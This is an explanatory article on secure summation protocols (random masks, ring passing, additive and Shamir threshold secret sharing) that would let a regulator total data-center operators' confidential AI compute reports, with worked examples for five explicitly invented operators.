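# Summing data-center operators' confidential compute reports with secret shares and cancelling masks

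## Why operators' compute would be summed without showing each figure

Secure summation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several parties learn the total of their private numbers without revealing the individual numbers. It is part of secure multiparty computation, a field that the forum post *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* traces to Andrew Yao's 1982 puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth.

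Operators are companies or institutions that run data centers. Each operator has one figure per reporting period, the amount of computation its machines did, and treats it as confidential. A regulator wants the total. To produce it, each operator can either split its figure into random-looking shares and hand them to different parties, or add random masks that cancel once all the reports are in. The arithmetic is easy either way. It is harder to handle an operator that stops responding halfway, a late report, or a very small group.

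### What the figure measures

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. The cheapest way to estimate an operator's figure is a multiplication, which Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call the theoretical compute budget: the peak speed of the chips, times the hours in use, times an assumed utilization (the share of peak speed that real work achieves). Take an operator with 100,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Over a 90-day quarter, about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization, those chips perform

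100,000 × 10^15 × 7,800,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Cloud companies already have most of the data needed to estimate compute use, because they bill customers for machines by the second, the hour or the month. They can also measure it with the performance counters in chips, which record how many instructions the chips have executed. Power draw is a rougher guide, since it does not rise in proportion to the work done. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching a tamper-resistant monitoring processor to each chip, and suggests that this processor could scan the code the chip runs and count the operations in it.

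These methods do not all yield the same number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a training run that an operator declares as 10^25 FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because the software recomputed intermediate results to save memory. If one operator reports the first kind of figure and another reports the second, their sum measures neither. The operators have to agree on a definition before any cryptography starts.

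### Why operators would keep it secret

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that organizations declare the large AI clusters they own and what they use them for, with confidentiality-preserving technology protecting the declarations. It treats declarations of use as more sensitive because they would contain algorithms and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. A FLOP figure alone contains neither, so the case for keeping it secret has to rest on commercial grounds.

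Operators have a reasonable, if limited, case for keeping their individual figures private. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount of hardware a customer uses, and for how long, is enough to show whether the customer could have trained a model above a given scale. A rival who saw an operator's figures each quarter could reason the same way, and might notice a big training run starting or demand falling. *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis (Lu, 2025), anticipates that cloud companies may object to compulsory reporting as harmful to their business models, customer relationships and public commitments to privacy.

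Lu also thinks the US government could probably compel companies to disclose such figures, since they are factual and companies already record them in the ordinary course of business. A regulator within one country might therefore demand every figure and promise to keep it confidential. Secure summation is useful when operators, or their governments, do not trust that promise.

### Who would use the total

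A regulator that knows where AI chips are and who owns them still has limited information about how they are used. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, propose reports of large-scale usage to provide more, and add that accurate usage data would help estimate AI's environmental impact. Heim and colleagues mention that national trends in compute use could inform policy. A total across operators can serve purposes like these without anyone learning how much compute each operator used.

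Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, directed cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. While the order was in force, Heim and colleagues proposed extending this duty to domestic customers. Lu records that the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Usage reporting still appears in plans for international agreements, including five of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU*.

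The most developed use is compute accounting. In Scher and Thiergart's version, an operator adds up all the chip use it has declared and an inspector has verified, then compares the total with what its chips could have done in that period. If too little capacity remains for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out.

Their version adds up the workloads of a single operator. Extending it to several operators could let a regulator rule out a forbidden training run without seeing each operator's figure. Suppose operators A (the one with 100,000 chips), B, C and D have verified use of 31, 12, 25 and 9, in units of 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 77. If all their chips together could realistically have done 85, then 8 units are unaccounted for. No operator can have used more than its own capacity, so no single operator's gap exceeds 8, and the four gaps add up to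 only 8. If an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, which is 10 units, the unaccounted-for compute is too small for one, even if it were spread over several operators' data centers, an evasion that worries Scher and Thiergart. If the gap were 15, the regulator would have grounds for suspicion but wouldn't know which operator to question.

Accounting across operators looks plausible for a handful of them with well-measured chips, but hopeless for the whole world. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At the speed and utilization assumed for A, those chips would perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in a quarter. A run of 10^26 would be roughly one six-hundredth of that, so an error of 0.2% in the world total would hide it. Capacity also has to be calculated at a realistic speed. At peak speed, A alone could have done 78 units, and the gap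 between that and the 31 it did would be much larger than the threshold.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, argues that aggregates such as a model's training FLOP are too coarse to catch covert development, and calls for evidence on every individual workload. A sum over operators is even coarser, so it is better suited to statistics and a first check on a small group than to policing a treaty.

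Heim and colleagues raise another problem well suited to summing. A customer could buy 4 × 10^25 FLOP from each of three cloud companies, stay below a reporting threshold of 10^26 at each, and use 1.2 × 10^26 in total. They suggest that cloud companies share information in a privacy-preserving way to spot such splitting. Each company's figure would then be the compute it sold to one customer, and only the sum would need to be compared with the threshold.

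### The trusted accountant

The four operators could each give their figure in private to an accountant they all trust, who would add the figures and announce only the total, 77. This is the benchmark for every protocol that follows. Nobody should learn more from a protocol's messages than they would from the accountant's announcement. *Secure Multi-party Computation for Cloud-based Control* (2019) states the same standard in general terms: the inputs and all intermediate results stay private, but the output is revealed. The standard doesn't cover anything that can be inferred from the total itself, since the accountant's announcement would reveal that too.

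Hiring a real accountant creates what Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call the recursive oversight problem. Whoever oversees a flow of information ends up knowing more than anyone else and could misuse that knowledge, so somebody has to watch the overseer. Sastry and colleagues point out that information can also leak when staff move between a regulator and competing firms, or across borders. For international agreements, Petrie and Aarne doubt that all sides would grant any existing body deep visibility into their AI programs.

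Baker and colleagues suggest using hardware in the accountant's role, such as a computing cluster that would take in a lot of data and release only a verdict, and whose security both sides could confirm. Checking what an AI workload did may well need such hardware, but ordinary computers can add four numbers using secret shares or masks.

In these protocols, the accountant is replaced by an aggregator, which collects the protected reports and computes the total without being able to read any single report. The aggregator may be the regulator itself or a contractor. According to the ICO's *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, all the parties may learn the result or only some of them. If only the regulator sees the total of 77, the operators learn nothing about one another. If the regulator publishes it, A can subtract its own 31 to find that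 its three rivals did 46 between them.

### Hiding a number by wrapping around

Both techniques use arithmetic that wraps around at a number called the modulus, R, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. With R = 100, the only values are 0 to 99, and we add or subtract 100 to bring any other result back into that range. So 77 + 40 gives 17, and 17 − 40 gives 77 again. As long as the true total is below R, wrapping along the way doesn't change the final answer. Suppose everyone knows that the four operators' total must be below 100 units.

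Now let A draw a random number from 0 to 99, each value being equally likely, and add it to its figure. Say it draws 85. Then 31 + 85 = 116, which wraps to 16, and A sends 16. What can a reader of that message infer? If A's figure were 0, the mask must have been 16. If it were 50, the mask must have been 66. For every possible figure exactly one mask leads to 16, and A was equally likely to draw any of them. In the language of probability, with x for A's figure,

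Pr(x, given the message 16) = Pr(x) × (1/100) ÷ (1/100) = Pr(x).

Seeing the message does not change the reader's beliefs about x at all, however much computing power the reader has.

The mask hides A's figure only if the addition wraps around at 100 and A uses each mask once. With ordinary addition, a message of 16 would prove that A's figure is 16 or less, and a message of 198 would prove that it is 99. If A's figure rises to 40 in the next quarter and A adds 85 again, it sends 25, and anyone who kept the first message can see that A's compute grew by 9 units.

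The regulator can't use a masked figure on its own, so the masks have to cancel when the figures are added. Suppose the four operators hold the masks 85, 40, 62 and 13. These add up to 200, which wraps to 0.

| Operator | Figure | Mask | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 85 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 40 | 52 |
| C | 25 | 62 | 87 |
| D | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Sum, wrapped at 100 | 77 | 0 | 77 |

The aggregator gets the correct total by adding four messages that are each meaningless on their own. The operators still need a way to get masks that cancel without anyone knowing all of them.

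### What the parties might try

If a dealer draws and distributes the four masks but sees no messages, the dealer learns nothing about the figures. The aggregator, who sees the messages but not the masks, learns only the total. But the two could collude, meaning they could pool what they know to uncover other parties' figures. By subtracting the masks from the messages, they would recover all four. Describing a protocol as private is therefore incomplete without specifying which parties, and how many of them, could collude and still fail to uncover anyone else's figure.

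A second assumption is that the parties are honest but curious, meaning that they follow the protocol exactly but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. This seems a fair starting point for supervised companies, which have a lot to lose if they are caught deviating. It is less safe between rival states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* instead assumes covert adversaries, who will break the rules whenever the expected gain outweighs the risk of detection. In every version of the scheme, an operator can follow the protocol perfectly and still submit a false figure, because it can mask a false number as easily as a real one.

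Nobody seems to have published a proposal for running such a protocol on operators' compute reports, or a trial of one. Heim and colleagues come closest with a suggestion about information sharing between cloud companies, but they don't name a protocol. Bluemke and colleagues list secure multiparty computation among the tools for AI governance, but their use cases, such as auditing models and governing them jointly, don't include adding up compute. The evidence on how these protocols perform in practice comes from other kinds of data.

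## Turning a compute report into a number that can be added safely

Once the figures are hidden, nobody can check the reports for an operator that counted differently from the rest or typed too many zeros. So the operators need to agree in advance on the whole encoding, meaning every step from measured computation to whole number. This includes the definition of an operation.

### One counting rule

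The reporting period is the easiest part to define. Every operator should count the operations its chips performed between the same two moments, including the part of a long training run that falls inside the quarter. An operator that performs 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a quarter performs about 3.6 × 10^25 a day, so counting an extra day would be a significant error.

Precision is harder to account for, because AI chips can calculate with numbers 16 bits long, 8 bits long or shorter, and they do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. In its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) tells them to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. This rule is simple, but an operator's figure could roughly double if its customers move from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, even though the same chips are running just as hard. Operators could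 instead weight each operation by the length of its numbers, so that an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, but they would then need records of the precision each job used.

Operators may also differ in whether they count repeated operations. The Commission's guidelines say that developers "need not" include recomputation done to save memory, which accounted for a third of the operations in Scher and Thiergart's example. One developer can therefore include it and another leave it out while both follow the guidelines. Developers may also choose how to estimate compute. One method, the theoretical compute budget, is based on chips and hours. Another is based on the model's design, counting about six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text for a standard large language model, and automatically leaves out recomputation. An operator that rents out its chips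 may not know the design of its customers' models, so the first method suits it better.

The guidelines accept any estimate that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30 percent. That may be good enough for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold. But when operators' figures are added together, a 30 percent error in the largest figure can exceed the entire smallest figure.

Rented chips are counted twice if both owner and tenant report them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the compute they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by the research group Epoch AI, and Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. Petrie and Aarne handle a similar problem within a single cluster by keeping a separate count for every source, so that overlaps show. A secret sum hides the separate counts, so the reporting rule has to prevent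 overlaps in advance. The simplest rule is probably that whoever runs the data center reports the chips, and tenants don't.

### Five invented operators

From here on, the example has five operators, A to E, instead of the earlier four. The operators and all their figures are invented. Each operator counts its compute in units of 10^24 FLOP, rounded to the nearest whole unit.

| Operator | Count before rounding (10^24 FLOP) | Figure |
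|---|---|---|
| A | 3,200.3 | 3,200 |
| B | 2,099.8 | 2,100 |
| C | 1,400.4 | 1,400 |
| D | 899.7 | 900 |
| E | 400.2 | 400 |
| Total | 8,000.4 | 8,000 |

The invented operators' sizes are realistic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations a second in the Commission's worked example. At 40 percent utilization it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in a 90-day quarter, so A's figure corresponds to slightly more than a million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total. At the same speed and utilization, Google's figure would be about 15,400 units, roughly twice the total for the five invented operators.

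### From one number to a short list

A regulator may want to know how much of the total went into training models and how much into inference (running them for users). In that case, each operator submits a list of numbers in a fixed order. Operator A might report 1,900 for training, 1,100 for inference and 200 for everything else, and operator B might report 800, 1,200 and 100. The protocol adds the lists entry by entry, which gives 2,700, 2,300 and 300 for these two operators. Each entry needs its own fresh mask.

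Summing each cell of a table separately is routine in practice. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016) describe software that does this for employers' wage data in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*. It runs the same protocol in parallel on every labelled cell. The labels must be final before the first report comes in. Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) found in *PETs in Practice* that the organizers of that wage study could not change the questions once collection had started.

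The categories need to be defined as carefully as the count. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains a new model on the best 10. Writing the answers is computationally inference, but the Commission's guidelines count the compute for all 100 toward training, unless the results are publicly accessible. If A reports this kind of compute as training and B reports it as inference, the grand total is still right, but both category totals are wrong.

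Rounding the three entries separately triples the largest possible rounding error in the grand total. Operators could avoid this by submitting the overall figure as a fourth entry, though the published categories might then add up to a few units more or less than the published total.

### How large the modulus must be

If each figure lies between 0 and R_U − 1, then n operators can reach at most n(R_U − 1) together. Zero is a possible total too, so the arithmetic needs one more value than that:

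R ≥ n(R_U − 1) + 1.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) uses the smallest modulus this rule allows when calculating how much communication a protocol for summing data from mobile phones requires. A larger modulus also works.

In the example, no figure may exceed 20,000, so R_U is 20,001. With five operators, R must be at least 5 × 20,000 + 1 = 100,001. The example uses R = 100,003, the smallest prime that is large enough. One way of handling dropouts involves division, which needs a prime modulus, though addition alone does not. A sixth operator would raise the minimum to 120,001, so a group that expects to grow should start with a larger modulus.

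Whether a cap of 20,000 is high enough depends on how operations are counted. Google's 15,400 units would fit under it, but that estimate is based on the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so if Google's chips did only 8-bit work at the same utilization, and every operation counted equally, its figure would be near 31,000. Epoch AI's estimates also describe the end of 2025, and a cap for a real agreement would have to allow for several years of growth.

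### Why raw FLOP overflow

If operators skipped the unit and added raw FLOP, A's figure would be 3.2 × 10^27. Writing it down takes 92 bits, since it lies between 2^91 (about 2.5 × 10^27) and 2^92 (about 5.0 × 10^27). The largest whole number that most programming languages handle by default has 64 bits and stops at about 1.8 × 10^19. Software that silently drops the extra bits would store A's count as about 1.1 × 10^19, which is too small by a factor of 290 million. Floating-point numbers, which computers use for very large values, could hold the count approximately, but masks cancel only when the arithmetic is exact.

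One fix is a 128-bit modulus, which can hold values up to about 3.4 × 10^38. That is enough to sum reports from 17 billion operators at 2 × 10^28 FLOP each, the raw equivalent of the cap. An intermediate size may be too small. Petrie and Aarne allot 96 bits to a single chip's count, which is more than enough, but five operators at the cap would total 10^29 FLOP, which needs 97 bits.

The other cure is the coarser unit, which turns A's count into 3,200, a 12-bit number. The price is rounding. Rounding to the nearest unit u moves each figure by at most u/2, so the total of n figures is off by at most

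n × u/2 = 5 × 0.5 × 10^24 = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Rounding to the nearest unit can shift the total by at most 2.5 units in 8,000, or 0.03 percent. The errors usually cancel in part, and in the table they add up to 0.4 units. If every operator rounded down instead, the total could be almost five units too low and would never be too high.

A coarse unit erases very small contributors, since anything below 5 × 10^23 FLOP rounds to zero. The Commission's guidelines list eight unnamed models with about a billion parameters each, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP apiece. All but the largest of these training runs would round to zero. This rounding hardly matters for operators with hundreds of thousands of chips.

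The coarser unit seems better than a 128-bit sum. A 128-bit sum would keep all 28 digits of A's count, though perhaps only the first two or three are meaningful, while people can check a figure like 3,200 by eye. The extra traffic from 128-bit numbers would be negligible, since each operator sends only a few.

### A wrong total that looks right

Suppose E's staff use 10^21 FLOP as the unit by mistake and enter 400,000 instead of 400. The five figures now add up to 407,600. Modulo 100,003, that wraps around four times and comes out as

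407,600 − 4 × 100,003 = 7,588.

The regulator was expecting something near 8,000 and has no reason to doubt 7,588. Even if it did doubt the total, E's masked report would not identify E as the source of the problem, so all five operators would have to recheck their own records and run the protocol again.

A much larger modulus would have exposed this mistake. With R = 2^64, which Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues give as a suitable choice, the total would have been 407,600, which is impossible because five figures of at most 20,000 cannot add up to more than 100,000. The total still wouldn't have shown who was responsible. If E had been wrong by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, the total would have been 11,600, which is plausible under any modulus.

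The best place to catch such errors is the operator's own computer, before masking. The software can reject any figure above the cap and prompt for confirmation if a figure differs sharply from the previous quarter's. The Boston wage software warns users about suspicious entries because one malformed submission ruins the whole sum.

A dishonest operator can disable a check that runs on its own machine. It could then enter 99,003, which would in effect subtract 1,000 from everyone else's total, because 99,003 and −1,000 are the same number modulo 100,003. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues doesn't check for this. They mention zero-knowledge proofs as a remedy, which would let a participant prove that its hidden number is in the permitted range without revealing it, but they judged in 2017 that a single such proof would require more resources than their entire protocol. Data-center operators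 with three or four numbers each could handle such proofs more easily than phones could.

### The Pacesetters collection

In March 2018, an input limit that was too low interrupted a data collection for the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, which wanted to know how much the companies in its Pacesetters Initiative were spending with local minority-owned businesses. Over one week, nine firms submitted four data points each through software that a Boston University team had adapted from its wage-data system. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues) reports that the software accepted no value above 2^32 − 1, or about 4.3 billion, and one firm needed to enter a larger number.

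The team changed the modulus to 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, during the collection. By the size rule, nine firms can then enter up to about 122 billion each. But some of the shares the computers already held would give wrong values under the larger modulus. With a modulus of 100, for example, the shares 85 and 46 represent 31, because their sum of 131 wraps around. With a modulus of 1,000, they represent 131. Pairs that never wrapped would still be correct, but nobody is allowed to combine a pair to check whether it wrapped. The team therefore used JIFF, its own general-purpose library, to rebuild all the shares inside a secure computation that kept the firms' figures hidden.

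The repair revealed only that the affected firm's value was above the old limit. Lapets and colleagues note that anyone could have inferred this from public earnings reports, so the harm was small. They also warn that recovering from an incorrect submission is often impossible. In this case, however, the software had rejected the number, and the firm noticed.

The same leak could matter more for compute. If an operator announced mid-quarter that a cap of 20,000 units was too low, its rivals would learn that it had used more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the output of about 6.5 million H100s in a quarter at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI's public estimates cover how many chips a company owns, but not how heavily it uses them. Setting the cap several times higher than anyone could plausibly need would make such an announcement unnecessary, and with figures this small it adds only a few bits to each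 message.

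## Splitting each figure into shares held by the other operators

Operators A to E now need to add 3,200, 2,100, 1,400, 900 and 400 modulo 100,003 without a dealer who knows all the masks. The simplest way is to pass a running total around a ring.

### The ring and its neighbors

Ranbaduge, Vatsalan and Christen (2020), in *Secure Multi-party Summation Protocols*, credit the ring to Clifton and colleagues, who proposed it in 2002 for finding patterns in databases held by several organizations. Operator A draws a random number from 0 to 100,002, say 98,500, adds its own figure and sends the result to B. Each later operator adds its figure to the number it receives and passes the result on.

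| Message | Sender's contribution | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 98,500 + 3,200 | 1,697 |
| B to C | 2,100 | 3,797 |
| C to D | 1,400 | 5,197 |
| D to E | 900 | 6,097 |
| E to A | 400 | 6,497 |

When the number comes back, A subtracts 98,500 and gets −92,003, which wraps to 8,000. A's random start is a mask, so no other operator can learn anything from the number it receives.

An operator's two neighbors can work out its figure by comparing their messages. B knows that it sent 3,797 to C, and D knows that it received 5,197 from C, so C's figure is the difference, 1,400. B and E can do the same to A once they know the total. The number grew by 4,800 between the message B received and the one E sent, so A must have contributed the remaining 3,200 of the total. Changing the order every quarter only changes which pairs can do this, since every operator in a ring has two neighbors.

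Ranbaduge and colleagues illustrate the attack with three parties, but any two of three operators who know the total can find the third's figure by subtracting their own, whatever protocol they use. The ring is worse than a trusted accountant only when there are four or more operators. With an accountant, B and D could work out only that A, C and E did 5,000 units in total.

### Additive shares

C's two neighbors can work out its figure because together they hold all the information needed to find it. Additive sharing spreads that information across all n operators.

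1. Operator i splits its figure into n additive shares, random-looking numbers that satisfy s_i1 + s_i2 + … + s_in = x_i modulo R. It draws all but one of them at random and chooses the last to make the sum come out right.
2. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other operators, privately.
3. Operator j adds up the shares it now holds, one from each operator including itself, and publishes the result as its partial sum.
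4. Anyone can add the n partial sums modulo R to get the total.

The total is correct because the partial sums contain every share exactly once, and the shares of each figure add up to that figure. The table below shows the protocol for A, B and C alone. Each row shows how one operator split its figure, and each column shows what one operator holds.

| Figure | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
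|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,200 | 86,084 | 71,204 | 45,918 |
| B: 2,100 | 15,660 | 24,072 | 62,371 |
| C: 1,400 | 90,417 | 33,845 | 77,144 |
| Partial sum | 92,158 | 29,118 | 85,430 |

The partial sums add up to 206,706, which wraps to 6,700, the correct total for these three.

Suppose B and C pool the shares they received from A. Together these make 17,119, so A's figure must be 17,119 plus the share that A kept. That share hides the figure just as a random mask would, and the same is true whichever share is missing. For any figure x and any n − 1 of its shares,

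Pr(these n − 1 shares, given x) = 1/R^(n−1),

and since x does not appear on the right-hand side, the shares are no evidence about it.

Publishing the partial sums reveals only the total. If C, D and E collude in the full group of five, they can work out that A and B did 5,300 units together, but not how much of this was A's, because A and B sent each other shares that nobody else saw. Ranbaduge and colleagues conclude that additive sharing withstands collusion by up to n − 2 of the n operators. No protocol can do better if the colluding operators learn the total, since n − 1 of them can subtract their own figures from it to get the remaining operator's.

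All this assumes that the messages really are private. An eavesdropper who reads everything A sends and receives can take A's published partial sum, subtract the shares that came in and add back the shares that went out:

92,158 − (15,660 + 90,417) + (71,204 + 45,918) = 103,203,

which wraps to 3,200. The operators therefore have to encrypt the shares they send. The shares themselves would withstand unlimited computing power, but the encryption around them usually would not.

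### An operator that vanishes

An operator that disappears before sending any shares does little harm, because the others can leave it out. Disappearing after the exchange does much more damage. Suppose C has exchanged shares but disappears before publishing its partial sum, 85,430. A and B can add their own partial sums, but the result, 21,273, is meaningless. They can't recover even the total of their own two figures, because C holds a share of each. Recovery in additive sharing requires "every single share", according to TU Graz's *Secret Sharing*.

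A and B still know their own figures, so they can start again with fresh shares. But the new total will leave out C's compute, and another operator may drop out of the second attempt. If each operator has an independent 95 percent chance of finishing, a group of five gets its total 77 percent of the time and a group of ten 60 percent.

Cryptographers met this problem in electronic voting in the 1980s. *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms* (Benaloh, 1987) describes an earlier scheme, which Benaloh designed with Moti Yung, that divided vote counting among several tellers. All the tellers would have had to conspire to learn how someone voted, but if even one failed to finish, there was no count. Benaloh solved this by sharing the votes with a method that still produces a count if some tellers fail to finish.

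### Shamir's method

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and 252 keys each, so Shamir uses a curve instead.

Two points determine a straight line. If a secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, someone who knows one point on the line can't tell where it crosses, while someone who knows two points can. Three points are needed for a parabola, and t points for a polynomial of degree t − 1. To share its figure with a threshold of t, operator i draws t − 1 random coefficients from 0 to R − 1 and forms

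f_i(z) = x_i + a_1 z + a_2 z² + … + a_(t−1) z^(t−1) modulo R.

Operator i gives f_i(1) to the first operator, f_i(2) to the second, and so on. These values are threshold shares. Operator i's figure is f_i(0), which it gives to no one.

Any t shares are enough to find f_i(0), by a procedure called interpolation. Each share is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added. If the shares come from the operators numbered in a set S, the weight for operator j is

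w_j = the product of m/(m − j) over every other m in S.

For operators 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, so f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) for any parabola.

Any t − 1 shares reveal nothing, for much the same reason as with additive shares. Suppose t = 3 and A has used 3,200 + 41,250z + 17,306z². B then holds 54,921 and C holds 82,698. If they guess that A's figure is 10,000, the parabola 10,000 + 2,249z + 85,108z² fits both their shares. Every other guess also has exactly one parabola that fits, and A was equally likely to draw any of them.

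### Adding the shares instead of the figures

Shamir's method can add figures as well as store them because adding two polynomials adds their values at every point, including zero. Benaloh describes the result as "the sum of the shares of the secrets are shares of the sum". If one operator holds a share of A's figure and a share of B's, adding the two shares gives a share of A's and B's total.

The protocol follows the same steps as additive sharing but uses threshold shares. Princeton University's lecture notes *Polynomials and Cryptography* (2025) present it as a way for students to compute their average salary. With five operators, a threshold of 3 and random coefficients, the shares might look like this.

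| Figure | Held by A (z = 1) | Held by B (z = 2) | Held by C (z = 3) | Held by D (z = 4) | Held by E (z = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,200 | 61,756 | 54,921 | 82,698 | 45,084 | 42,082 |
| B: 2,100 | 43,088 | 90,027 | 42,914 | 1,752 | 66,544 |
| C: 1,400 | 2,050 | 90,937 | 68,055 | 33,407 | 86,996 |
| D: 900 | 5,450 | 71,290 | 98,417 | 86,831 | 36,532 |
| E: 400 | 15,550 | 69,661 | 62,730 | 94,760 | 65,748 |
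| Partial sum | 27,891 | 76,827 | 54,805 | 61,828 | 97,896 |

Now suppose D and E go silent after the exchange, so only A, B and C publish their partial sums. The total is

3 × 27,891 − 3 × 76,827 + 54,805 = −92,003,

which wraps to 8,000. This includes the figures of D and E, because the other three hold enough shares of them. With the same 95 percent chance of finishing as before, at least three of the five operators would finish 99.9 percent of the time.

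If B and D are the silent ones instead, the weights for operators 1, 3 and 5 are 15/8, −10/8 and 3/8. Multiplying by the top halves of these fractions gives

15 × 27,891 − 10 × 54,805 + 3 × 97,896 = 164,003,

which wraps to 64,000, and dividing by 8 gives 8,000. This division is the reason for choosing a prime modulus. With a modulus of 100,008, which is a multiple of 8, a total of 20,501 would also give 64,000 when multiplied by 8, and nobody could tell it from 8,000.

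Benaloh proved that the partial sums reveal nothing besides the total, as long as fewer than t operators collude. For example, B and C already know their own partial sums. Once they learn that the total is 8,000, they have three points on the combined parabola and can calculate that A's partial sum is 27,891, so they learn nothing new when A publishes it.

The operators must agree on whose figures to count before they add up their shares. If E's connection failed after its shares had reached A and B but not C, A and B might include E while C left it out. The three partial sums would no longer come from the same parabola, and interpolation would give the wrong total, 45,273. The aggregator can prevent this by announcing which operators to count after they exchange shares and before they add them.

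When more than t operators publish, the extra partial sums work as a check. If D mistakenly publishes 61,829, which is 1 too high, then B, C and D give a total of 8,003, while A, B and C give 8,000. All four groups of three that leave D out agree on 8,000, so if only one partial sum is wrong, it must be D's. Additive sharing offers no such check, because any set of partial sums, even one with an error, adds up to a possible total.

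An operator could also send out shares that don't lie on one parabola, and the total would then depend on which operators went silent. In Benaloh's test for this, the operator publishes its shares in encrypted form, along with perhaps 100 encrypted random polynomials. The others choose some of the random polynomials for it to decrypt. It adds its real polynomial to each of the rest and decrypts only the sums. If everything it decrypts has degree t − 1 or less, the real polynomial almost certainly does too. The random polynomials in the sums keep the figure hidden. The test isn't needed if all operators follow the protocol, though it would also catch faulty software.

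### What the threshold costs

The property that rescues the total also lets any t operators open anyone's figure. If B, C and D pool their shares of A's figure, the weights for operators 2, 3 and 4 give

6 × 54,921 − 8 × 82,698 + 3 × 45,084 = −196,806,

which wraps to 3,200. With additive shares, the same three operators would have learned only that A and E did 3,600 units between them.

With n operators, a threshold of t tolerates n − t dropouts and t − 1 colluders. These two numbers always add up to n − 1, so tolerating one more dropout means tolerating one fewer colluder. Shamir suggests n = 2t − 1, which makes the two numbers equal and gives five operators a threshold of 3. The Princeton notes use half the group, rounded up. For ten operators that would be 5, which would let half the group open every figure, so 6 seems better.

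Lowering the threshold from n, as in additive sharing, to n − 1 sacrifices almost no privacy. With five operators and a threshold of 4, the total can be recovered even if one operator drops out, and three colluding operators still learn nothing beyond the total. Four could reconstruct the fifth's figure, but if they know the total, they can find that figure by subtraction anyway. A threshold of 5 is safer only if the regulator alone sees the partial sums and keeps the total to itself. Otherwise, simplicity seems to be the only reason to choose additive shares over a threshold of n − 1.

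Lowering the threshold weakens the protection, partly because nobody would notice the collusion. B, C and D could reconstruct A's figure on their own computers without sending A or the regulator any message, and could do so years later if they had kept their shares. The operators could promise to delete their shares once the total is out, but they couldn't prove they had. They should at least draw new polynomials every quarter because, as Shamir points out, shares exposed at different times can't be combined if they come from different polynomials.

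A threshold also counts operators without accounting for how independent they are. Three companies that rent chips from one another, or share a major investor, may be more likely to cooperate than three rivals. Before choosing a threshold of 3, the group would need to consider which three members might cooperate.

### Why the length of the shares hardly matters

Bonawitz and colleagues rejected secret sharing of the data itself for their mobile phone protocol because each share is as long as all the data a user wants to add. Shamir lists the same property as an advantage, since a share is never longer than the secret. Whether share length is a problem depends on how much data there is and how many people must receive a share.

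The objection is decisive for phones. One case in Bonawitz and colleagues' paper has 1,024 users, each with about a million 16-bit numbers. One share of a user's data takes 3.4 megabytes, so a phone sending a share to every other user would upload about 3.5 gigabytes. The paper's protocol, which applies Shamir's method only to short keys, needs about 3.6 megabytes per user.

For ten operators with four numbers each and a cap of 20,000 units per number, the modulus has 18 bits, so a share of all four numbers takes 72 bits, or 9 bytes. Each operator sends nine shares, receives nine and publishes one partial sum, for a total of 171 bytes. Exchanging 256-bit public keys to encrypt the shares raises this to about 490 bytes. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula for their protocol, the same operator would need about 2,120 bytes, mostly for keys and shares of keys. On these assumptions, sharing the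 figures directly takes less traffic for up to 44 numbers per operator. Even with 10,000 numbers per operator, direct sharing would take less than half a megabyte.

The number of messages grows with the square of the number of operators, because each operator sends a share to every other. Five operators would exchange 20 messages a quarter, and ten would exchange 90. Ranbaduge and colleagues timed 10,000 separate sums among ten parties. Additive sharing took 73 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds per sum, and the ring took 15 seconds in total. They ran all the parties on a single server, so a real network would add delays, but hardly enough to matter for a quarterly report.

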